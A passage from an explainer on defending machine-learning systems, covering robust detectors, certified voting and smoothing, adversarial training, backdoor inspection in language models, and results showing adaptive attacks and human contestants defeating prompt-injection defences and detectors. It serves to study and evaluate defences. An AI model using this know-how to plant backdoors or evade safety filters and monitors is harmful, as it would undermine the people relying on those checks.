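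Robust estimators are somewhat less precise on clean data. If the data follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57% more examples than the mean to be equally precise.

These ideas also apply to learners. Nelson cites 2004 results by Christmann and Steinwart suggesting that some common loss functions, with a suitable penalty on complexity, give a bounded influence. This limits the effect of any one example, but an attacker who controls 3% of a large data set has many examples and can make them all push the learner in the same direction.

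### A robust version of the traffic detector

The detector of network floods described earlier was a good candidate for this treatment because it measures variation by the variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. Nelson and his colleagues built a replacement called Antidote, which uses the *median absolute deviation*, the median of the values' distances from their own median. For 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 this is 1, and it is still 1 after the attacker changes the 14 to 1,000. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, rises from 1.6 to 442. Antidote also sets its alarm threshold with medians, because a robust model would help little if the threshold were easy to move.

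An attacker who saw only the traffic at his own entry point got about half as many floods past Antidote as past the original detector, however much junk traffic he added. Surprisingly, an attacker with perfect knowledge of the whole network, who had optimised his junk against the original detector, produced the least effective kind against Antidote.

Antidote's advantage over the original detector was larger against the gradual attack. After ten weeks in which the junk grew by 2% a week, the original detector missed more than half of the floods, while Antidote missed fewer than 20%. When the junk grew by 5% or 15% a week, the attacker's success against Antidote peaked after a few weeks and then fell, because Antidote recognised more and more of the junk and excluded it from the next round of training. These runs used simulated traffic because the real traffic changed so much from week to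 week that the original detector often worked badly even without an attack.

On clean data, Antidote was only slightly worse than the original, and it was better once junk raised traffic by 5%. It also removed most of the weakness on the route between Chicago and Los Angeles. But it has not clearly solved the problem, because a high miss rate can still be high after being halved, and Nelson left open what an attacker could do with junk designed for Antidote.

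### Voting among models that share no data

Unlike the defences described so far, the one in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) can guarantee a particular answer. The defender divides the training data into *k* parts, trains a separate model on each part, and lets the models vote. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example, so adding or removing one example changes one part, one model and at most one vote.

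Suppose that 11 models vote on an email, 8 for "spam" and 3 for "legitimate". An attacker who adds one training message can at most turn one vote, which makes it 7 to 4. A second message makes it 6 to 5, and the answer is still "spam". It takes a third to reverse it. The answer is therefore certain to survive any two insertions or removals. In general, if the winning class *c* has *n_c* votes, the number of changes that the answer will survive is

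$$\bar\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The extra term 𝟙[*c′* < *c*] is 1 if the rival class *c′* comes before *c* in the list and 0 otherwise, because ties go to the earlier class. With "legitimate" listed first, the example gives (8 − 4)/2 = 2. Altering an existing training example counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion.

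The guarantee holds for each answer separately, whatever the poisoned data looks like, so it covers the targeted attacks that RONI misses. It also covers backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect without the poisoned data. It shows only that a limited number of changes to the training data could not have altered the answer, which may still be wrong.

The difficulty is that each model trains on little data. A defender with 25 models needs a vote of at least 23 to 2 to guarantee an answer against the ten emails of the dictionary attack. But splitting an inbox of 1,000 messages among 25 models leaves 40 for each, and models trained on so few messages will often disagree.

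Results on images show the same trade-off. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that can be learned from small samples, Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the test answers against more than 500 insertions or removals. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs of ten kinds of object, they could do so against nine. A variant for attackers who can change labels but not images tolerated more changes, over 600 labels on MNIST and over 300 on CIFAR-10, because each model could use all the images and only its labels were restricted to its own share.

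Training several models need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, reasoned that a model that learns from less data can be smaller. The computation in most neural networks grows with the square of their width, so *k* models whose width is divided by √*k* should need about as much computation as one full-width model. With 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, training 16 small models took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for one large model. Classifying 50,000 images took 119 seconds instead of 15, because narrowing a model saves less computation once it is already narrow. But even a unanimous vote of 16 models guarantees an answer against at most eight changes to the 1.28 million training images.

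Later schemes improve the guarantee. For example, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) lets each part of the data contribute to several models in a fixed pattern. Further gains may be small, though. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the models learn as efficiently as any can.

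A defender can make the method more useful by assigning data to parts by contributor instead of by example. Each account then affects only one vote, however many examples it submits. By the same argument, the guarantee then holds up to a given number of hostile accounts rather than hostile examples, which suits a service whose users can each submit hundreds of examples.

### What is left for large models

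Voting does not scale to language models. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents were enough for an attack to succeed. Guaranteeing an answer against that many would require a lead of 500 votes, and so at least 500 separately trained models. RONI would require retraining for every candidate document. For these models, a defender has to rely on provenance, filtering and inspection, none of which offers a comparable guarantee.

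Provenance is a record of where each piece of data came from and who could have changed it. The simplest provenance tool is a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. When a data set is only a list of web addresses, its publisher can include a hash of each page. A developer who discards every page that no longer matches its hash is safe from an attacker who later buys a listed domain. There is strong mathematical evidence for this protection, but it covers only changes made after the publisher calculated the hashes. A page that already contained a hostile comment will still match. The developer also loses every page that its owner has legitimately updated. For a purchased model, a matching hash shows that the weights are the ones the supplier released, but doesn't show how the supplier trained them.

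Developers already routinely filter web text, mainly to improve its quality. In the simulation by Graf and colleagues, this filtering greatly increased the number of comments that an attacker would have to post. But the usual filters are not designed to detect poison, and an attacker can choose pages that are likely to pass. A filter designed to detect oddities would probably also miss the ordinary-looking technical documents that worked best in the agent study by Hu and colleagues. Developers could more directly close the route that Graf and colleagues studied by dropping comment sections when extracting text, but this would also remove a good deal of honest discussion.

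Inspection looks for a backdoor in the finished model. With an image classifier, a defender can search, for each possible answer, for the smallest pattern that makes the model give that answer whatever picture the pattern is added to. If one answer needs a much smaller pattern than the others, someone may have planted that pattern. Language models are harder to search because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers, and the defender may not know which behaviour to look for. Access to the weights helps, because a program can then calculate which changes to the input make a suspected behaviour more likely instead of trying changes blindly.

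A tester who guesses the right trigger may still miss the backdoor. The earlier estimate for the largest model in the agent study was a success rate of 8% per attempt. At that rate, the tester would need 36 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing the malicious command at least once. A tester who ran each prompt only once would most likely record the model as clean.

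## Protect the deployed model

Exploratory attacks are possible even when the training data is clean, because every trained model makes some mistakes that an attacker can look for. A defender can make those mistakes harder to find, or change the model so that an attacker can reach fewer of them. Nearly all of these defenses make the model worse for honest users in some way.

### Keeping quiet, and lying

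The simplest measure is to reveal less about the model. Complete secrecy is unrealistic, but an organisation can at least train its own model instead of sharing one with thousands of others. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues described this trade-off for intrusion detectors. A detector trained only on its own network has little normal traffic to learn from, and cannot learn about a new intrusion until that intrusion reaches the network. A shared detector can adapt sooner, but an attacker who obtains a copy can test intrusions against it in private, without a query limit.

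A defender can also limit the feedback that attackers receive. Mail services do this when they stop sending bounce messages and loading remote images, since either can reveal to a spammer what happened to a message. Without bounces, however, honest senders don't learn that a filter has blocked their mail. Returning a label instead of a score is usually a better tradeoff, because few users need the score, while an attacker can use it to calculate a linear filter's weights.

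Some feedback always remains, because a spammer can open an account and look in the inbox. Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu (2018), in *'Security Theater'*, tested attacks that used only 1,000 accept-or-reject answers and knowledge of the features. In one attack, the attacker starts from inputs that the model accepts, such as ordinary mail, changes them at random, keeps those that still pass, and blends pairs of them into 2,000 new inputs. On ten data sets, three of them from security, linear models accepted 97.7% of the new inputs on average. That figure overstates the danger, because the experiment did not check that the inputs could still do any harm. A blend of two legitimate emails will probably pass a filter, but it won't advertise the spammer's product. The result is better evidence that an attacker can use accept-or-reject answers to map much of what a model accepts.

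A defender who suspects an account can also give it false answers. For example, a mail service could deliver a suspected tester's spam to the tester's own inbox and block it everywhere else. Barreno and colleagues suggested making it look as if the detector had never learned one intrusion, so that a sudden rise in attempts at it would reveal an attacker. But if the suspicion is wrong, an honest user gets the false answers. The deception also fails once the attacker compares the account with one that nobody suspects, or notices that a "delivered" campaign brings in no orders.

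### Randomised answers

A system can also make its answers unreliable on purpose by randomizing them. The model estimates the probability that an input is harmful, and the system labels the input "harmful" with that probability and "benign" otherwise.

Suppose that each reply is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. An attacker who sends the same message 15 times and takes the majority gets the right answer whenever at least eight replies are right. The chance of that is

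$$\sum_{k=8}^{15} \binom{15}{k}\, 0.7^{k}\, 0.3^{15-k} \approx 0.95$$

If the defender adds random errors to the model's answers, an attacker can repeat a query and take the majority reply. At a 30% error rate, the attacker needs 15 queries to be 95% certain of the right answer, while honest users, who send each message once, get a wrong answer 30% of the time. A 10% error rate hardly slows the attacker, since the majority of three replies is right 97% of the time. To make the attacker need about 270 queries for 95% certainty, the defender would have to get 45% of honest users' answers wrong, which is close to tossing a coin.

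The extra queries hinder the attacker only if queries are limited. The earlier attack, which tested 1,000 words with 1,006 queries, would now take 15,090. At 700 queries per account before the weekly retraining, the attacker would need 22 accounts instead of two. About 5% of the majority results would still be wrong, but the attacker can recheck the few words that look useful.

The defender can prevent simple averaging by calculating the noise from the message and a secret key, so that repeating a message always gets the same answer. However, the attacker can send 15 messages that differ only in some trivial way, such as an extra comma, and take the majority answer. If the system removes trivial differences first, the attacker has to find changes that survive, which takes more work.

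Fixed noise also creates a new weakness. At a 30% error rate, the filter wrongly accepts three in ten variants of a spam message, so a spammer finds an accepted one after three or four tries on average. The filter will then accept that variant every time. With fresh noise on each copy, only about 30% of the copies would get through, though that is still too many.

Adding noise only near the decision boundary does less harm. If 2% of honest mail falls in that band, a 30% error rate there affects 0.6% of honest mail. An attacker who has to work near the boundary still needs as many queries as if the noise were everywhere. Randomising the detection threshold for digital watermarks similarly increased the number of probes needed to remove the mark. For classifiers, these figures support Barreno and colleagues' expectation that randomisation would be appropriate in only a few situations.

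### Features that are hard to fake

Spammers misspell telltale words because many filters treat each spelling as a separate word. In 2006, Sculley and colleagues used character sequences instead of whole words. In a simple version, the filter cuts "mortgage" into the overlapping pieces *mor*, *ort*, *rtg*, *tga*, *gag* and *age*. The misspelling "mortg4ge" still contains the first three, so the filter recognises half of the pieces. But innocent words can share pieces with suspicious ones. For example, "specialist" contains all of "cialis". The method also does nothing against a spammer who uses a synonym.

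An attacker may also delete a feature. Globerson and Roweis built a support vector machine that allows for the loss of the most valuable features when choosing which to use. Two hypothetical spam filters illustrate the effect. Both look for the same five words and block messages scoring above 5. The first gives one word a weight of 8 and the others 0.5 each, and the second gives every word a weight of 2. A spam with all five words scores 10 on both. Deleting the word that the first filter weights most heavily gets the spam past that filter with a score of 2, while the spammer must delete three words to get past the second. But the second filter misses a spam that contains only that heavily weighted word, which the first would block.

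Anagram, an intrusion detector, counters mimicry attacks that pad an exploit with normal-looking bytes. It examines sequences of bytes, typically three to seven long, because these are harder for an attacker to match than the frequencies of single bytes. It also picks several parts of each packet at random and tests them separately, so the padding has to disguise every part the detector might pick. If a random part exposes the exploit half the time, three independent parts expose it 87.5% of the time. Randomizing the parts is better than randomizing the detector's answers, because a normal packet should look normal whichever parts are tested. But small parts contain less evidence, so some false alarms are likely. With three parts, as in the example above, an attacker who can retry freely will also get through after eight attempts on average.

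These protections don't help if the features are unrelated to the harm. Mahoney and Chan found that a widely used set of test traffic contained accidental differences between normal and hostile packets. A detector could score well by learning those differences, and an attacker whose traffic lacked them would go undetected.

### Training on attacked inputs

In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues built a classifier that accounts for the attacker's changes to inputs. It is more likely to label an innocent-looking input hostile if a rational attacker would have produced that input by altering a hostile one. The method assumes that the attacker makes the best possible changes against the original classifier. When an attacker changes nothing, the new classifier mislabels some inputs that the original labeled correctly.

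*Adversarial training* makes fewer assumptions about the attacker's reasoning. It is a more thorough form of the retraining on altered spam that restored Lowd and Meek's filters. The learner minimises the loss on the worst version of each example within an allowed region:

$$\min_{f} \sum_{(x,y) \in X} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(y, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here δ is the change to the input, and ε is the most that any one feature may change. For small images, researchers often set ε to 8/255, so the attacker can make each colour value up to 8 steps lighter or darker on a scale from 0 to 255. In each round, a program alters a batch of training images to attack the current model, and the learner then trains on the altered images with their correct labels. With ten attack steps per batch, training takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual.

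*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with ordinary models. RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and its newest model dates from 2024. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a strong later result. In the table, CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes of object, and ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

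| Images and largest change | Robust model | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on clean images | Best ordinary model, clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Leaderboard's most robust | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 74.97% | 95.76% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Leaderboard's most robust | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Leaderboard's most robust | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

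On CIFAR-10, the leaderboard's most robust model makes about 13 times as many mistakes on clean images as the best ordinary model, and it still misclassifies a quarter of the images under attacks that people would barely notice. Part of the gap in clean accuracy comes from comparing different designs. Where Bunzel could match a robust model to an ordinary one of the same design, the robust model's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 7.9 percentage points lower on average.

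Some of the loss seems to come from a shortage of data. When Wu and colleagues trained a smaller network only on CIFAR-10 images, it scored 77% on clean images and 57% under an attack somewhat weaker than AutoAttack. When 90% of the training images came from an image generator, the network scored 94% and 74%. More data can therefore improve both figures if the defender has the resources to produce it and train on it.

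Larger changes are harder to resist, even with adversarial training. In experiments with small adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10, *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports a robust accuracy of 47% against changes of 8/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255. A model that always gave the same answer would score 10%. Protection against one kind of change may also not extend to another. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across several ways of measuring the size of a change, averaged over ten robust models. Robust accuracy describes only the attacks in the test, and many earlier defences failed once somebody designed an attack for them.

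### Certifying a region around each input

*Randomised smoothing* can guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter an answer. The system makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A small change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and because the old and new clouds mostly overlap, the vote cannot change much. As *RRISE* (2026) explains, if a noisy copy falls in the winning class with probability *p_A* above one half, the answer is safe from any change shorter than

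$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and *R* is a straight-line distance. With σ = 0.5, a *p_A* of 90% gives a radius of 0.64, and 99% gives 1.16. The noise harms honest users less here than in randomised answers, because it mostly averages out before they see a result.

The system can only estimate *p_A*, so it uses a lower bound that depends on the number of copies. If 100 copies all agree, *p_A* is at least 93.3% with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.5σ. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the radius is 3.8σ. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which extends the method to models that handle both images and text, gives formulas for how the radius shrinks with fewer copies.

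The most obvious drawback is the amount of computation. Experiments from 2019 used up to 100,000 copies per ImageNet image, and certifying 50,000 images took over 1,500 hours of graphics-processor time, or nearly two minutes per image. *RRISE* avoids most of this work by training a second network to predict the vote, and it adds a calibration step so that the radii hold with high probability.

Larger guarantees also hold for fewer inputs. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that an earlier method certified correct answers for 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5, but only 29.2% at a radius of 3, with distance measured by adding up the changes to all features. The paper's own method reaches 86.1% and 81.0% at those radii. However, it calculates the effect of the noise from a linear approximation of the model, so a defender should check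 how accurate that approximation is before treating these numbers as guarantees.

A certificate can also use a different measure of distance from the attack. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. Changing each by only 8/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, so a certificate with a radius of 0.5 does not rule out this attack. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) acknowledges the same mismatch between its certificates, which use straight-line distance, and its test attacks, which limit the change to each feature. The detector exceeded its certified results by up to 30 percentage points against these attacks, but they were built using a substitute model and may have been weaker than attacks built directly against the detector.

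Formal verification avoids the noise by proving directly from a network's structure and weights that no change within a region alters the answer. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this method takes a lot of computation, scales poorly and supports only some of the operations that networks use. Neither kind of proof suits an email with hidden instructions for an assistant, because even one short added sentence can be harmful, so it matters more to limit what a deceived assistant is allowed to do.

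### Noticing the probing

Searches for the boundary leave traces, such as the roughly 1,000 near-copies of one message that the earlier test of 1,000 words sends. In 2006, Barreno and colleagues proposed grouping recent inputs by similarity and treating the sudden appearance of a large group near the boundary as a sign of probing. This requires the service to store and compare its users' inputs, which reduces everyone's privacy. The method will also flag some honest users, such as a shop testing twenty versions of an advertisement.

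An attacker who uses many accounts is harder to detect because each account shows only a small part of the pattern. Suppose an account triggers an alarm when it sends more than 50 near-identical messages in a week. An attacker with one account triggers it early in the word test. With 50 accounts, the attacker sends about 20 messages from each and triggers nothing. The service can compare messages across accounts, but this requires far more comparisons and produces many more innocent matches, since thousands of people forward the same newsletter. If a service with a million honest accounts wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it has to distinguish 1,000 honest accounts from the attacker's 50.

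Barreno and colleagues compared detecting probes to detecting port scans, in which an intruder tests a computer's network ports to see which respond. Attackers and defenders have been in an arms race over port scans for years. Probes may be even harder to recognise because, as Sethi and colleagues point out, they arrive through the same channel as everyone else's inputs. One of the attacks Sethi and colleagues tested starts from accepted inputs and scatters probes around them, so a detector that looks for clusters near the model's decision boundary might miss it. Another trains a substitute model on probes near the boundary and should be easier to notice.

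Vassilev and colleagues cite research showing that detecting individual hostile inputs is as hard as building a model that resists them. A membership test that uses a single query leaves no series of queries to detect. When a defender does find a series, blocking the account immediately shows the attacker which behaviour to avoid. Retraining the model or feeding the account false answers reveals less.

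### The worst case and the average

In 2010, Barreno and colleagues stressed that changing an algorithm to withstand worst-case attacks will generally make it less effective on average. Papers on new defences can make this loss of effectiveness look small. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, describes a modest loss of clean accuracy as a common trade-off, but it measures the loss against networks that were already adversarially trained, while a buyer needs the comparison with an undefended model.

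That comparison shows how common attacks must be before the defence is worth having. The leaderboard's most robust CIFAR-10 model gets 6.4% of clean images and 24.7% of attacked ones wrong. If the ordinary model gets 0.5% of clean images and every attacked one wrong, and all mistakes are equally harmful, the robust model does less harm only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, the break-even point falls to about 0.8%. A service that screens uploaded pictures for banned material could well be above that level, while an app that sorts holiday photographs is almost certainly below it.

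## Test the defence against attackers who adapt to it

The defender moves first in both of the 2010 games because a defender must deploy a defence before attackers can respond to it. The attacker can then study the defence and choose whatever works best against it. A test with a fixed list of attacks reverses this order, because the defender can adjust the defence until it stops everything on the list. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that the defence will stop the next attack. Researchers call an attack *adaptive* if its designer knew the defence it targets.

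In 2006 Barreno and colleagues warned that rating learners by how they perform under one particular type of attack would lead to an arms race, in which attackers devise types that the evaluation did not cover. Biggio and colleagues later recommended a "proactive" arms race, in which the designer acts as both attacker and defender before releasing the system. They expected that attackers would then need more time and skill to find a weakness, which would slow the real arms race but not end it.

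The experiments described earlier tested Antidote and RONI only against attacks that weren't designed to defeat them. An attacker who knew about RONI might split the dictionary among many messages, so that no single message does enough harm for RONI to reject it.

### Anticipating the next disguise

The classifier by Dalvi and colleagues uses known costs for the attacker to change each feature and for the defender to measure it. It then raises its estimate of how often hostile inputs will look like the attacker's best disguise.

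Suppose that one sales pitch makes up 5% of all spam, and that its cheapest disguise looks like a meeting reminder. Such reminders make up 1% of legitimate mail and 0.1% of spam. If half of all mail is spam, an ordinary filter gives a reminder a 9% chance of being spam and delivers it. The new filter expects the pitch to arrive in disguise, so it assumes that 5.1% of spam will look like a reminder. The chance that a reminder is spam is now 84%, and the filter blocks it. (These numbers are invented.)

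If the spammer doesn't use the disguise, ten out of eleven reminders are still legitimate, and the new filter blocks them all. If both kinds of error are equally bad, blocking reminders is worthwhile only when more than 18% of the pitches arrive in disguise. The defender therefore needs to know both how attackers would adapt and how many of them do.

The method also has to anticipate the attacker's next move, as Barreno and colleagues pointed out in 2010. A spammer who notices that the filter now blocks reminders can switch to the next-easiest disguise, perhaps a delivery notice. The defender can calculate that response too, but the spammer can respond again.

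### Committing first

Equilibrium models avoid this endless sequence by assuming that the attacker sees the defender's choice and makes the best possible reply. The defender then picks the option whose best reply does the least damage. Economists call a game in which one player commits first a Stackelberg game. If the attacker gains whatever the defender loses, the defender solves

$$\min_{H}\;\max_{A}\;C(H, A)$$

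where *C* is the defender's cost when the defender uses procedure *H* and the attacker uses *A*. Adversarial training has the same form, with the change to each input as the attacker's move.

Suppose a mail service can afford only one of two filters, and spammers can either swap words or put their text into images. The table gives invented figures for the share of spam that gets through.

| | Swapped words | Text in images |
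|---|---|---|
| Filter designed for words | 10% | 60% |
| Filter designed for images | 50% | 20% |

If all of last month's spam used swapped words, a test on that spam favours the word filter, which lets 10% through, over the image filter, which lets 50% through. Once the service installs the word filter, spammers switch to images and get 60% through. A defender who expects this switch chooses the image filter, because spammers can get at most 50% through it.

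Choosing a filter at random for each message does better still. If the service uses the word filter 37.5% of the time, 35% of the spam gets through whichever method the spammer picks. This holds even if the spammer knows the percentages, as long as they can't predict the choice for a particular message. But a spammer who can resend a message, and gets a fresh random choice each time, needs only about three tries on average to get it through.

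Which filter is better can also depend on how much each kind of evasion earns the attacker. If image spam sells only a tenth as well as word-swapped spam, a spammer facing the word filter earns more from the 10% of word-swapped messages that pass than from the 60% of image messages that do. The word filter is then the better choice.

These calculations need a complete table, which cannot include an attack that nobody has thought of. *Deception games*, in which players influence the information that others see, have the same problem. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that such models typically assume all players know how far the others can manipulate the data. An equilibrium model is therefore useful for choosing among known options, but it cannot show that a defence will survive a new attack.

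### Following the best expert

In 2010 Barreno and colleagues also described a method that assumes nothing about the attacker's strategy. The defender runs *M* classifiers, called experts, each perhaps designed for a different security property. In each of *K* rounds, the attacker chooses how to generate the next input, the experts classify it, and the defender combines their predictions into one. The defender then learns the true label and adjusts the weight of each expert.

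In a common version, the defender follows one expert picked at random in proportion to its weight, and multiplies an expert's weight by a fixed number slightly below 1 each time it errs. The defender's *regret* is the number of mistakes beyond those of the expert that turns out to have been best. With a suitable multiplier, a standard result bounds the expected regret per round:

$$\frac{\text{regret}}{K} \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{2K}}$$

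For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, this is about 1.1%, or 107 extra mistakes. The multiplier is then about 0.958, so an expert that has made 100 more mistakes than another has about 1.4% of the other's weight. The bound holds even if the attacker changes strategy every round.

The bound only compares the defender with the best expert. If every expert misses 40% of the attacks, the defender may miss about 41% and still satisfy the bound. The experts could easily all fail like this, since attacks often transfer between models trained on similar data. Barreno and colleagues suggest adding a new expert whenever an attack succeeds, but by then the attack has done some harm. The method also needs the true label of every input, and a defender may not learn about an intrusion that all the experts missed.

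### Three rounds of broken image defences

Theory gives no general guarantee that a defence works, so researchers have to try to break each one. Much of what they know about doing this comes from work on image classifiers.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten methods for detecting altered images, drawn from the first seven papers to propose such methods. They considered attackers who were unaware of the detector, who knew how it worked but not its parameters, and who knew everything about it. Six of the methods did significantly worse than previously believed even against a strong attack that was not adapted to the detector. Against attacks tailored to each method, five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. One detector caught 98.5% of altered handwritten digits when the attacker was unaware of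 it. An attacker who knew everything about it evaded it every time and had to change the images only about 10% more.

A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had just accepted. All nine papers claimed, without proof, that their methods withstood an attacker with full access to the model. Most attacks on image classifiers follow the *gradient*, which shows how small changes to the image affect the model's error. Seven of the nine defences made the gradient useless to the attacker but did not remove the errors. With suitable attacks, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9% for six of these defences and to 55% for the seventh. These figures leave out the adversarial training that some of the original papers had combined with their defence. The other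 two defences were forms of adversarial training. They were 47% and 15% accurate under attack, the second when changes to the image were half as large.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They selected thirteen recent defences from three major conferences, almost all of which had been tested this way by their own designers, and circumvented every one. Most of the defended models were no more robust than the baseline models.

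Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technical tools to break the thirteen defences. Many of the designers had tested their defence with an attack adapted to an earlier one, without changing it to suit their own. Twelve of the thirteen design teams accepted that the new attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences for variety, so the result can't be used to estimate how many defences in general would fail. But they reported on every defence they selected, so they did not get this result by leaving out defences they failed to break.

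Adversarial training is the main defence that has withstood adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in experiments, though it scales poorly with model size and has the drawbacks described earlier.

### The same mistake with language models

Designers of defences for language models mostly went back to testing against fixed lists of known attacks, or ran standard attack programs without adapting them to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested twelve of these defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks mainly came from programs that propose a text, score the system's response and try again.

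| Approach | Defence | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Extra instructions in the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
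| Check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | MELON | 95% |
| Check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |

Static attacks had succeeded against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching as little as 1% of the time, and against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. Readers can't use the table to rank the defences, because the tests used different tasks and models. The attacker also had a lot of help. For example, the program attacking the detectors received the detector's confidence score after each attempt.

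Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes, and the contestants beat every challenge. The program and the contestants both attacked a subset of the scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all. Against image classifiers, by contrast, programs find attacks far better than people do. A defender who tests a language model only with programs may therefore approve a system that a person could break.

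Later results mostly show the same effect, but its size varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports new tests of seven of the same twelve defences on small open models. Using the most successful attack of each kind against each defence, the average attack success rate on one model was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On another model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. The tests used 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so the success rates would probably be lower on ordinary cases.

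Privacy defences have the same problem. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) examines membership inference against tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. An attack's score is the probability that it ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. Removing the most revealing tokens cut a naive attack's score to 0.548, but an attacker who knew about the removal scored 0.694.

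### Defences that have held so far

*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports a better result for a training method. The researchers trained a new attacker against each model. It succeeded 94% of the time against the undefended version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and 1% of the time against the defended one. Fixed jailbreak templates succeeded only 12.2% of the time against the undefended model, so a test using only those templates would have made even that model look fairly safe. The team that proposed the defence also ran this test, and the thirteen image defences are a good reason to wait for an independent attempt to break it.

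Checks outside the model look more promising than defences within it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes campaigns of 500 rounds in which an attacker tried to make a model disclose protected information. The strongest defences that relied on the model itself lasted 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so a 200-round test would not have revealed their weakness. No protected information leaked through a filter on the model's output in 15,000 attacks.

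*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a defence with two parts. The first is a structural rule that decides which sources can authorise an action. No attacker broke this rule, even with full knowledge, though it protects only the actions it covers. The second part works on the text itself and weakened modestly under attack. Every successful attack on it changed only the task or the format of the answer, for instance by making the model produce a haiku. Checks outside the model do better, perhaps because clever wording can persuade a model but can't change a rule that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

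The evidence for Progent, another defence that works outside the model, is harder to judge. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), an adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time and the standard attack 4.2%. An attacker who knows the defence can always fall back on the standard attack, so the best adaptive attack should succeed at least as often. According to the paper, the 2.6% figure may be due to a weak attack as much as to a strong defence.

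### How to run the test

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives detailed advice for testing defences against altered inputs, and much of it applies to other attacks. The tester starts by turning the threat model into a claim that an experiment can refute, such as "at most 5% of spam passes if the spammer changes up to ten words and sends up to 1,000 probes". An attack that changes thirty words would not refute this claim, but it might show that the claim is too narrow to be useful.

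The tester gets full knowledge of the defence, including its code and parameters. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers generated anew for each input, if the secret is easy to replace and queries cannot reveal it. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

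Next, the tester works out why existing attacks fail and designs new ones that avoid the problem. The new attacks should target the complete system, including its detectors and filters, since an input that causes the model to make an error may still be caught by a detector. To test a defence of the training process, the tester designs poison to pass the data filter, as Koh and colleagues did, and then trains the model on it. Attacks that the defender used in training are a poor test on their own because the defence may fit them too closely. A better test includes different kinds of attack, such as one that uses the model's internals, one that uses only its outputs and one built on a substitute model. For a language model, people should also try to get past the defence themselves.

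The tester should repeat each attack with a range of budgets, measured in changed words, queries or poisoned examples. The resulting curve shows where the defence begins to fail. Like the other results in this table, it can also reveal a faulty test. Most of those other results come from Carlini and colleagues or Athalye and colleagues.

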